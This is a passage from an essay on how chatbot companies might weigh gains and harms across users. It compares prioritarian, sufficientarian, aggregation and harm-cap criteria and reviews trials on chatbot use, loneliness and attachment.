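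Their main example is Instant Job Notifications, a feature that alerts job seekers within minutes when a suitable job appears. The feature increased overall engagement and made engagement more equal across members. The published increase was 6.72% for members with weak professional networks and 2.66% for well-connected members. LinkedIn multiplied its figures by a random number for confidentiality, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The researchers suggest that poorly connected members had been less likely to hear about jobs through people they knew. Early alerts also reached job seekers before a long list of other applicants could put them off.

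Changes with no average effect often affected some users anyway. In one case, LinkedIn promoted a feature without any average loss to the rest of the site, so a standard A/B test would have shown no harm. But engagement became more unequal, and the company eventually dropped the change.

These results show that a large company can check every experiment for distributional effects at a reasonable cost, and LinkedIn released its code for others to use. They are much weaker evidence about harm, because the experiments measured things like sessions and job applications. Sending fewer notifications to the most engaged members also reduced inequality, but the index doesn't show whether those members were grateful or worse off. With a chatbot, more engagement among the least engaged users might be harmful. Like any measure of final levels, the index also doesn't show who gained and who lost.

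### Choosing without knowing one's position

Asking the public which principle an AI system should follow would take the choice away from executives, but people may pick the principle that favours them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested whether people choose differently when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant was grouped with three bots and earned a bonus for harvesting trees. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, by helping those in the rich fields, or help those who started with the fewest trees.

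The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose the assistant's principle either before they learned which field they had (behind the "veil") or afterwards (the control group). The table gives odds ratios for choosing to help the worst off. A ratio of 2 means the odds of that choice were twice as high behind the veil as in the control group.

| Study | People recruited | Distinctive feature | Odds ratio |
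|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with moving characters | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked for a second choice. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose money by doing so again. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest were less likely to keep their choice when it stopped favouring them, and only 29% of the veil group did. Attitudes to risk explained little of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained much more. This counts against the idea that people protect the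 worst off only because they fear being among them, and it differs from Harsanyi's prediction that people behind a veil would maximise the average.

The experiments give no value for e. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle "prioritarian", but it aimed to maximise the lowest harvest, which is max-min. Participants could not choose anything between the two principles, and the bonus was at most £1.50. The assistant was handing out help, so nobody had to decide whether to harm a few people for the sake of many. In study 5, participants still saw charts of what each person would get, but without the phrase "most disadvantaged" the veil had no detectable effect on their choice. That phrase may have helped people to see the moral question, or it may have hinted at the right answer.

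### A tutor that helped stronger students more

More recently, Google measured how the benefits of one of its own AI products varied with people's starting positions. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms used the feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Their students' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to those of students in the other classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

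Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score. The predicted gain was about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above the average and about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Because these predictions come from a straight line fitted to all students' results, they are weak evidence about the students at the very bottom.

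If every student learned at least a little more, an egalitarian would still regret that the gap between strong and weak students grew. A prioritarian would not, and would prefer the tutor to ordinary lessons. But the prioritarian would also want to know whether Google could build a tutor that helped weaker students more, even if its average effect were smaller. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, which announced the results for Google DeepMind, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged the achievement gap and called for tools that give the most help to the students who need it most.

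Some students may have lost out. The technical report's appendix gives an effect of −0.078 SD for grade 7 and about +0.35 SD for grade 8. The loss is small but statistically significant, and the estimate comes from only 16 classrooms and a statistical model that Google had not planned to use. Ghahramani's announcement does not mention it. If the loss is real, even the prioritarian has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and she can't tell from mathematics scores alone which students were worse off in life.

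### Risks to one person

The best-known objection to the priority view concerns choices that affect only one person. In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka changes Nagel's example so that the parent has a single child, who has a 50% chance of developing a severe disability. The parent must choose between the city and the suburb before finding out whether the child will develop it. The suburb would benefit a healthy child slightly more than the city would benefit a disabled one, so the suburb has the higher expected benefit for this child.

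Parfit gives numbers for such a case. Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. One option raises him to 20 if he is at 10, and the other raises him to 91 if he is at 80. His expected well-being is 50 under the first and 50.5 under the second. A prioritarian with e = 1 still chooses the first, because the product of its two possible outcomes is higher (20 × 80 = 1,600, compared with 10 × 91 = 910). This choice gives Tom lower expected well-being and benefits nobody else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argued that the priority view overlooks the difference between trade-offs within one person's life and trade-offs between people. They agree that when there are two children, we should favour the one who is worse off.

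Parfit replies with a case in which one of two people, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which. Otsuka would help whoever is at 10. But Tom's prospects are the same as when he was alone, so if he turns out to be badly off and we chose the other option, he seems to have the same complaint in both cases. Otsuka answers that the complaint is weaker when no one else is involved. He measures a person's well-being by the preferences that person would have if ideally rational. An aunt choosing for her only nephew may therefore pick the option with the higher expected utility, since he would rationally prefer it and no other child has a competing claim. *In Defence of the Priority View* defends the view in a more limited way, arguing that even if the view disregards the unity of a person's life, this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributing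 benefits between people.

The objection matters little for the invented update, because some users gain while others lose, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour the worse off in such conflicts. It is stronger against an AI assistant that advises one person. If a user asks whether to take a risky job that is clearly a good bet for her, a prioritarian assistant might steer her towards a safer one that is worse for her in expectation, which would be hard to justify to her.

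### Expected or final well-being

A similar problem arises when many people face the same risk. Suppose every user starts at 70, and an update gives each of them a 99% chance of rising to 71 and a 1% chance of falling to 20, with no way to predict who will fall. Each user's expected level rises to 70.49, so the update passes at every value of e if we apply the weights to expected levels. It fails at e = 2 if we apply them to final levels, because about 10,000 of every million users will end up at 20.

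Using final levels can therefore mean withholding an update that would benefit everyone in expectation. Parfit accepts this consequence, and credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with first noticing the conflict. If we know that an option will be better for whoever turns out to be badly off, Parfit thinks this can be reason enough to choose it, even if it is worse for everyone in expectation. He also gives some weight to people's prospects, and Otsuka calls this combination of final levels and prospects "hybrid" prioritarianism.

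Users' expected levels depend on what the company knows. If it studied its chat logs and found that the 10,000 users who lost out had something in common, their expected levels would fall well below 70 and the same update might be rejected. A company that judged by expected levels alone would have a reason not to study its logs. Judging by final levels removes that incentive, because the losses count whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

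### Users who were doing well before the harm

A vulnerable user is more likely than most to be harmed, but may not be badly off beforehand. Suppose everyone starts at 70, and an update raises 98% of users to 71 while the other 2% fall to 50. The average effect is +0.58 and each user who is harmed loses 20 points, as in the original example. But this update passes at e = 1, 2 and even 4, because the users it harms end up at 50 instead of 20.

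Prioritarians can say this is correct, since a person at 50 is less badly off than a person at 20. The weights also increase as someone falls, so a drop from 70 to 20 counts for more than a drop from 40 to 20. For this to work, though, the company has to measure the well-being of all users after the update, not only those who were already struggling.

But some people will think the users who fell to 50 have a complaint that their final level does not capture. The company made them worse off, and they might reasonably care more about that than about how they compare with users who were unhappy all along. The priority view gives no special weight to a loss as such.

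Who counts as worse off also depends on the period over which we judge well-being. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives from people who are worse off at the time, and both from people with the most urgent needs. He imagines choosing between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and giving the poor seaside holidays. If we favour the treatment even when the holidays would do more good, we are putting urgent needs ahead of people who are worse off overall. Parfit does not find that absurd, but he sets it aside as a different view.

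A teenager with a happy childhood who becomes psychotic after weeks of talking to a chatbot is very badly off during the episode, but her life as a whole may have been better than most. She would get high priority then if well-being were scored monthly, but lifetime scores might give higher priority to a middle-aged user who has been mildly unhappy for thirty years.

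## The case for minimum levels and limits on harm

Even if a company gives extra weight to badly off users, enough small gains elsewhere may outweigh their losses. Threshold criteria set fixed limits instead. One sets a minimum level of well-being that everyone should reach, another limits how much any one person may lose from a change, and a third caps the share of users whom a change may harm. People often confuse these criteria, but an update can meet one and breach another. A user whose well-being falls from 70 to 50 stays above a minimum of 30 but loses more than a ten-point limit would allow. If this happens to one user in a thousand, the update also stays within a 1% cap on the share harmed.

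### A minimum level for everyone

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters is whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that economic inequality has no moral importance in itself, and that we should care whether each person has enough money. He explained that "enough" here "pertains to meeting a standard rather than to reaching a limit" (quoted in Shields, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, 2012). For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be content with it.

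Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) applied the idea to well-being. Crisp imagines a choice between giving fine wine to some rich people and giving it to some even richer ones. A prioritarian has a reason to favour the less rich group, which Crisp finds absurd because neither group needs our compassion. Crisp thinks we should favour worse-off people "when, and only when, those worse-off are themselves badly off".

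Suppose the company in the running example draws its line at 30. Everyone is above the line without the update, but with it, 2% of users fall to 20, ten points below the line. The company can measure the failure by the headcount, meaning the share of users below the line, or by the total shortfall, meaning the sum of their distances below it. Among a million users, the update raises the headcount from zero to 2%, or 20,000 people, and the shortfall from zero to 200,000 points, so it fails by both measures.

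The two measures can give different answers about whom to help. A support team might be able to lift either 100 users from 29 to 31 or 100 others from 5 to 25. A headcount favours the first choice because it takes 100 people over the line and the second takes none. But the second choice reduces the shortfall by 2,000 points, compared with 100 for the first. A headcount can even favour taking from the worst off. If one user drops from 10 to zero so that another can rise from 28 to 30, one fewer person is below the line, but their combined shortfall grows from 22 points to 30. According to Shields, the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who defends headcounts, calls such cases "upward transfers".

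Counting the people below a minimum makes more sense when falling just short is as bad as falling far short. In Frankfurt's example, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and only forty units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, so it is better to give eight people enough. On a well-being questionnaire, however, someone who scores 29 is probably doing about as well as someone who scores 31, and much better than someone who scores 5. This is a good reason for a chatbot company to add up how far users fall below the minimum instead of counting how many do.

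Both measures depend heavily on where the line is.

| Line | Share below it, without → with the update | Average shortfall per user, without → with the update |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0 |
| 30 | 0% → 2% | 0 → 0.20 |
| 45 | 2% → 2% | 0.10 → 0.50 |
| 71 | 100% → 2% | 1.60 → 1.02 |

With the line at 15, neither the headcount nor the shortfall shows the harm. At 45, the headcount still doesn't show it, because the small group was already below the line. At 71, the update passes on both measures. The shortfall falls by 0.58 points, exactly the average effect, because comparing total shortfalls is the same as comparing averages once the line is as high as the best-off user's level.

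Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) is the best-known criticism of the view. Casal separates a positive thesis, that it is especially important for people to live above some line, from a negative thesis, which denies that further distributive principles matter. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* describes the negative thesis as applying once everyone has crossed the line. Suppose the company must choose between a change that lowers some users from 35 to 31 and one that lowers the same number from 90 to 86. Nobody falls below 30 in either case, so the negative thesis leaves no distributive reason to spare the people at 35. Raising the line would protect them, but a higher line makes it harder to explain why people just below it should take precedence over everyone above it. According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concluded that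 principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

The philosopher Carl Knight objects to giving absolute priority to making sure people have enough, partly because this ignores how large the competing benefits are and how many people would receive them. Such a rule would require the company to cancel an update that lowered one user from 30 to 29, even if the update raised all the others from 31 to 100. Knight suggests that sufficientarians can respond by balancing sufficiency against other considerations.

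Shields replies differently, keeping the line but dropping the negative thesis. On this view, we have weighty reasons to see that people have enough, and our reasons for benefiting them further change once they do. *Why not More Equality?* interprets Shields as agnostic about inequalities above the line, rather than indifferent to them like a traditional sufficientarian. One simple way to include this shift in the example is to count each point below 30 as worth several points above it. The small group loses ten points on each side of the line, so the update fails if a point below it counts for more than 3.9 points above. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea in similarly modest terms, as giving "at least some priority" to a person below the line over a person above it.

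This version survives Casal's objections, but it looks a lot like prioritarianism with a sharp change in the weights at the threshold. That change needs a justification, such as that people below the threshold can't work, sleep or look after themselves. A company that picked 30 because it was a round number couldn't justify choosing it over 15.

### One large loss against many small gains

A minimum level doesn't protect a user who falls from 70 to 50, but a limit on individual losses could. A limit of ten points would rule out both this update and the original. A limit of thirty points would permit both, but would still rule out the variant in which 2% of users fall from 70 to 20. That variant leaves the same final levels of well-being as the original update, so any minimum level would either permit both or rule out both.

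The best-known argument for protecting individuals in this way is T. M. Scanlon's transmitter-room case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match is on, with an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

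Scanlon's explanation is that we must be able to justify our choice to each person affected. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, since no one experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. In the running example, a member of the small group can object to losing 20 points if the update goes ahead, and the strongest objection to cancelling it is missing a one-point gain. When we compare these objections one person at a time, it does not matter that 980,000 people have the weaker one.

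Comparing complaints in pairs goes wrong when the smaller harms are also serious. If we could save either one person from death or a thousand people from losing both legs, the one has the strongest individual complaint, but many people would save the thousand. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise called partial aggregation, in which claims add up only if they are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. He counts a claim as relevant if the person who has it may put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Someone may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, so the loss of legs is relevant to a death, but headaches don't count against a death, however many there are, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid one.

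It is hard to believe that someone could justifiably keep one point of well-being when giving it up would spare a stranger a fall from 40 to 20. If she couldn't, the large group's gains are irrelevant and the update fails. But if the same average gain came from 19,600 people gaining 50 points each, those gains would clearly be relevant. They would total 980,000 points, compared with 400,000 points lost, and might well outweigh the losses. Partial aggregation therefore requires the company to know how both the gains and the losses are spread.

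Partial aggregation can also produce a cycle. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and a company can prevent only one of these harms:

- A: one user loses 20 points.
- B: ten users lose 5 points each.
- C: a hundred users lose 1 point each.

Between A and B, the five-point losses are relevant and total 50, so the company should prevent B. Between B and C, the one-point losses are relevant and total 100, so it should prevent C. But between C and A, the one-point losses are irrelevant, so it should prevent A. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on which options are available. When all three are available, the one-point losses don't count and the company should prevent B. That answer is coherent for someone who sees every option at once, but a company that tests each version only against the last could again end up back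 at a version it had already replaced.

### Risks judged beforehand or by their results

So far the company has known which users would lose. Now suppose an update raises everyone from 70 to 71 for a month but gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying, with no way to predict who will die. A user who would otherwise live another 40 years at 70 has 33,600 points to lose (70 for each of 480 months), so the risk lowers her expected total by about 0.03 points, far less than the one point she gains.

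The update is a good bet for every user beforehand, so nobody has a complaint at that point. But its results resemble the transmitter room case, because each user who dies loses the rest of her life so that others can have a slightly better month. Among a million users, there is a 63% chance that at least one will die, and among a hundred million, about a hundred will.

Judging by results alone would rule out most ordinary activities. Building and maintaining television transmitters occasionally kills workers, so the reasoning that requires interrupting the broadcast of a match to rescue Jones would also seem to forbid broadcasting it at all. Scanlon answered that a principle forbidding every risk of serious harm would restrict people too much, and that we may go ahead with risky activities if we take reasonable precautions.

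Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and leaves the survivors unharmed. About a thousand children will die if we use the second vaccine, and their complaints are stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg. Yet a parent could reasonably choose the second vaccine for her own child, and it is hard to see why a health service should not choose it for all of them.

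If we judge a plan beforehand, a lottery can make almost anything acceptable. If scientists drew one name from a million for a fatal experiment that would benefit everyone slightly, each person would face only a tiny risk. Frick replies that we must be able to justify each step of a plan when we come to it. Once the scientists have drawn a name, they cannot justify the experiment to that person. The vaccine has no such later step, because nobody decides to harm a particular child after the injection.

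Chatbots fall between these cases. When a company releases an update, it may not know which users will suffer. A month later it may be able to see that particular users are deteriorating, and keeping the update running for them is a new decision about people whose prospects are now poor. A company that justifies a release by the small risk each user faced at the start therefore has to keep monitoring what happens to them.

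### A cap on the share of people harmed

A company might accept that almost any change will leave some people worse off and try to limit how many. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) take this approach to public policy in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*. They think requiring an intervention to harm nobody is often unrealistic, so they look for the policy with the highest average benefit among those that keep harm below a set limit.

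Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, work out the best rule for deciding who gets a treatment when the outcome is either good or bad, such as surviving or dying. In a group of similar patients, the benefit rate is the share who would do well only with the treatment, and the harm rate is the share who would do well only without it. The average effect is the benefit rate minus the harm rate. A drug that helps 80% of one group and harms 20% has an average effect of 0.6. So does a drug that helps 60% of another group and has no effect on the rest, which means a doctor who looked only at averages would treat both groups.

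Under a cap, the best rule is to treat a group only if

benefit rate > (1 + β) × harm rate.

The number β is zero when the cap is too loose to affect who receives the drug, and it rises as the cap tightens. In the first group the benefit rate is four times the harm rate, so its members stop receiving the drug once β reaches 3. The second group continues to receive its drug at any β.

Scauda and colleagues extend this to choices among several treatments. They rank groups by average gain divided by the highest harm rate consistent with the data, since the actual harm rate cannot be measured directly in trials. In their worked example, the best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more on average, but as many as 15% of its members could fail under the treatment when they would otherwise have succeeded. In the second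 group, the treatment could harm at most 5%, because only 5% fail under it. The second group has priority because its score is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, compared with 50 ÷ 15 = 3.3 for the first.

Capping harm can reduce the overall benefit only slightly. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, capping the harm rate at 5% brought it down from about 15%, while the share of patients with good outcomes fell only from 56% to 52%. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, applied a cap to real data on an AI chatbot. In the original experiment, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group had a neutral conversation with it. Jin and Egami counted a conversation as a success if the person's belief score was below 50 afterwards, and as harmful if the score would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but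 not after the persuasive one. By a cautious estimate, giving the persuasive conversation to all 667 people in the test sample would harm 3.9% of them. A rule with a cap of 2.5% still gave it to 605 people, and the estimated success rate fell from 27.4% to 25.4%, a difference about as large as the standard error of either figure.

A cap of zero is far more restrictive. Under the rule in Wu and colleagues' paper, it would permit treatment only in groups where the treatment helps on average and harms nobody. The group in which a drug helps 80% and harms 20% would not get it. If the company also had to assume the worst about what it can't learn from its data, it could treat a group only if nobody in it did well without the treatment or everybody did well with it. Hardly any software update could meet that standard. A zero cap would also give the company no reason to choose an update that harmed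 one person over one that harmed thousands, since it would forbid both.

Any cap above zero permits a known amount of harm. Jin and Egami note that a cap of α allows up to mα of every m people to be harmed on average. At 2.5%, that is 25,000 in every million users. The update in the running example harms 20,000 per million, so it passes, even though it harms every member of the small group. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not guarantee protection to every individual or subgroup. Jin and Egami describe how to apply the cap within a subgroup, using only that subgroup's data. The update would then fail, provided the company knew which subgroup to check.

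Because a cap on the harm rate ignores the size of losses, it can also stop a company from undoing a mistake. Suppose the update is already out and the company wants to withdraw it. Withdrawal would take one point from 98% of users, and any ordinary cap on the harm rate would forbid that. Scauda and colleagues can cap the expected loss instead, but withdrawal still comes out worse, at 0.98 points per user against 0.40 for the original release. A cap of half a point per user would permit the release and then forbid its reversal. If the company compared both choices with having no update at all, withdrawal would harm nobody. Scauda and colleagues stress that harm is always relative to some reference policy, and a company that uses a cap needs a better reason for choosing a version as its reference than that it is already running.

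Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, instead cap the share of treated patients who do not get the good outcome. In one of their examples, half of treated 80-year-olds fail to recover, compared with 80% of untreated ones. The harm rate could still be zero, because the treated patients who failed to recover might not have recovered without treatment either. Their cap makes sense for a treatment with painful side effects, because patients who do not recover endure them without benefit. It suits a free chatbot feature less well, because a user the feature does not help may have lost nothing.

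### The verdicts compared

The table shows the result of applying each criterion to the original update and to the version in which everyone starts at 70 and the unlucky 2% fall to 50. The average effect is +0.58 in both.

| Criterion | 2% fall from 40 to 20 | 2% fall from 70 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Passes | Passes |
| Priority to the worse off, e = 1 | Passes, almost a tie | Passes |
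| Priority to the worse off, e = 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Max-min | Fails | Fails |
| Minimum level of 30 (headcount or shortfall) | Fails | Passes |
| No individual loss above 10 points | Fails | Fails |
| Partial aggregation, if one-point gains are irrelevant | Fails | Fails |
| Harm rate of at most 2.5% | Passes | Passes |
| Harm rate of at most 1% | Fails | Fails |

A real company would not know most of the numbers behind these verdicts. To apply a minimum level or a prioritarian weighting, it would need to know whether the people who lose were already badly off, as they would be if the harm fell mainly on isolated users or people in crisis. To apply a limit on individual losses, it would need to estimate how much worse off the system makes the worst-affected users, rather than how unhappy they are. A cap requires an estimate of how many people lose, and partial aggregation requires both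 that and an estimate of how the gains are spread. All of this depends on whether the company's tests can detect different effects in different users, and on whether it measures well-being or only approval. If the company could identify the people at risk in the running example and withhold the update from them, the large group would gain its point, the small group would stay at 40, and none of these criteria would count against the release.

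## Do heavy and isolated users fare worse?

The two criteria lead to different judgments mainly when a chatbot helps some people and harms others. Heavy users and isolated users are two groups that a chatbot might harm. In many surveys, people who use chatbots heavily or for company are lonelier or less happy than other users, but randomised studies provide mixed evidence on whether AI affects these people differently.

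Like the prevalence figures for users in crisis, these surveys don't show whether chatbots caused the problem. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more.

### Four randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid this problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT every day and varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to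 stop using AI.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Duration | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or free choice of topic | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | No significant effect of the assigned versions |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | 2,028 | Friend-like or distant chatbot; emotional or political topics | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | More attachment to the friend-like chatbot, no measurable benefit to health |
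| Kirk and colleagues, single use | 1,506 | The same versions | One session, with a follow-up about a month later | No effect on emotional or social health |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika or word games | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days or 1 day without AI assistants | 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after the longer break |

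Only the trials of Replika and of giving up AI compare using a chatbot with doing something else. The other two compare kinds of chatbot, so they could show that one kind is worse than another but not that people would be better off without a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that AI use harms people on average. Their participants were American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked their access to 36 AI sites. Those who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people differ). They also reported meeting more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. But the break had no significant effect on emotional state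 or on a broader measure of psychological well-being.

Uneven dropout may explain some of this result. About 26% of the control group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the group giving up AI, whose members stood to earn an $80 bonus rather than the control group's $6 or so. If control participants whose loneliness was easing were especially likely to leave, the trial would overstate the benefit of the break. The researchers got similar estimates when they reweighted the data for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

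The average does not show how evenly the benefit was spread, but participants' written answers suggest that it varied. In the group that gave up AI, about 42% described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. These answers cannot show how the same people would have fared if they had kept using AI.

### Does more use do more harm?

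Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, after adjustment for their initial loneliness. They also socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. These findings are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also made them lonelier.

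Published versions of the paper emphasise different findings. The March 2025 abstract reports that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. That analysis adjusted for daily minutes of use, which the assigned chatbot had itself affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The latest abstract is a better guide to what the randomisation showed. It reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, and worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

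The trial also included few heavy users in the ordinary sense. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A correlation at that level of use, whatever its cause, is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day.

Zhao and colleagues could test heavy use more directly, because they asked about it before the trial began. The people who used AI most each day did not benefit most from stopping, as they should have if daily use makes people lonelier. The effect of the break changed with daily time by an estimated 0.002 SD, which is practically zero (p = 0.965). But people with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more, by 0.109 SD (p = 0.021). If that figure is for each additional SD of account age, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.2 SD for someone whose account was one SD older than average, and hardly at all for someone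 whose account was one SD newer.

The researchers suggest that people build AI into their routines over the years, so stopping changes more of their lives. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in age, work or friendships, and any of these could explain the result. Because the break was randomly assigned, the trial can show its causal effect within each group of users, but it can't show that long use makes the effect larger. The result also needs to be replicated, because the trial was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and differences between groups are harder to detect than average effects.

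The finding on daily time is also limited because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so it compares moderate users with heavy ones. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. The trial therefore counts against the idea that harm rises steadily with minutes of use among ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about the lightest or most dependent users.

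Kirk and colleagues also compared more and less use across two trials. People in the larger trial had about 21 sessions with a chatbot, while those in the other had one. After adjustment for their earlier health, people who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had a single session, by 0.09 SD. People who discussed emotional topics for a month showed no difference. These results don't easily fit a simple account in which more conversation does more harm. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so they don't treat the comparison as causal.

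### Attachment without a measurable benefit

The strongest evidence on dependence comes from the randomised comparisons within the larger of these two trials. Kirk and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose weights Meta has made public. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector produced replies that were warmer, said more about the model itself and expressed more interest in a relationship with the user. Subtracting it made the replies formal and distant. The researchers varied how much of the vector they added or subtracted, which gave people five levels of friendliness. Participants were UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race.

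Compared with people given the distant versions, people given the friend-like versions felt sadder when each week's conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The friend-like versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). Attachment was highest with moderately friendly versions. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less friendly than that, so ordinary products may be close to the level that produces the most attachment.

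The topic of conversation affected health slightly more than friendliness did. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse among people who had talked about emotional matters than among those who had talked about politics. The people who had talked about emotional matters did no worse than people who had only one session, so the researchers suggest that these conversations displaced something more useful rather than doing direct damage. That interpretation depends on comparing two trials, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

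These averages do not rule out serious harm to a few people. If the friend-like versions had lowered the emotional health of 2% of participants by 1 SD and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would have been −0.02 SD, well inside the confidence interval.

To see how individuals changed, Kirk and colleagues fitted one trend to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was ("liking") and another to their sadness when the week's conversations ended ("wanting"). They then sorted people by the direction of the two trends.

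| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The researchers regard the last pattern as an early sign of dependence, because people addicted to drugs or gambling often crave things they no longer enjoy. Friend-like versions made the pattern about 4 percentage points more common than distant versions did, which is one additional person in every 23. The increase was about 9 points, or one in 11, when friend-like versions combined with emotional topics were compared with distant versions combined with political topics.

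This figure is the closest any of the trials comes to counting the people harmed. Epidemiologists call such a figure the "number needed to harm", but that term is too strong here. A person fits the pattern if one trend points up and the other down, even if both are slight, and nobody has shown that these people's health suffered. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which test for an effect in only one direction and make significance easier to reach. The result for friendliness alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline on an ordinary two-sided test.

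The pattern also emerged during the trial, so it doesn't identify anyone at risk beforehand. The main article reports no test of whether friend-like versions had different effects on people who began the trial lonely or depressed. The researchers repeated their analyses adjusting for characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI, and the results held up. But these adjustments only check whether the average effect remains, not whether the effect varies with any of these characteristics.

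Replika seems to have been less habit-forming in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of the 65 people who had played word games. But the games were *New York Times* puzzles, which many people play every day anyway. People who don't seek out an artificial companion may also not want one for long. If so, the result is weak evidence about people who do seek one out.

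### Are isolated users affected differently?

Guingrich and Graziano predicted that vulnerable people would report larger effects from chatbot use on their social lives than other users would. On the first day of the trial, they measured mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). They then used a clustering method to divide the chatbot users who finished the trial into 31 "vulnerable" people, who scored worse on all five measures, and 47 others. They found no significant difference between the two groups in the reported social effects.

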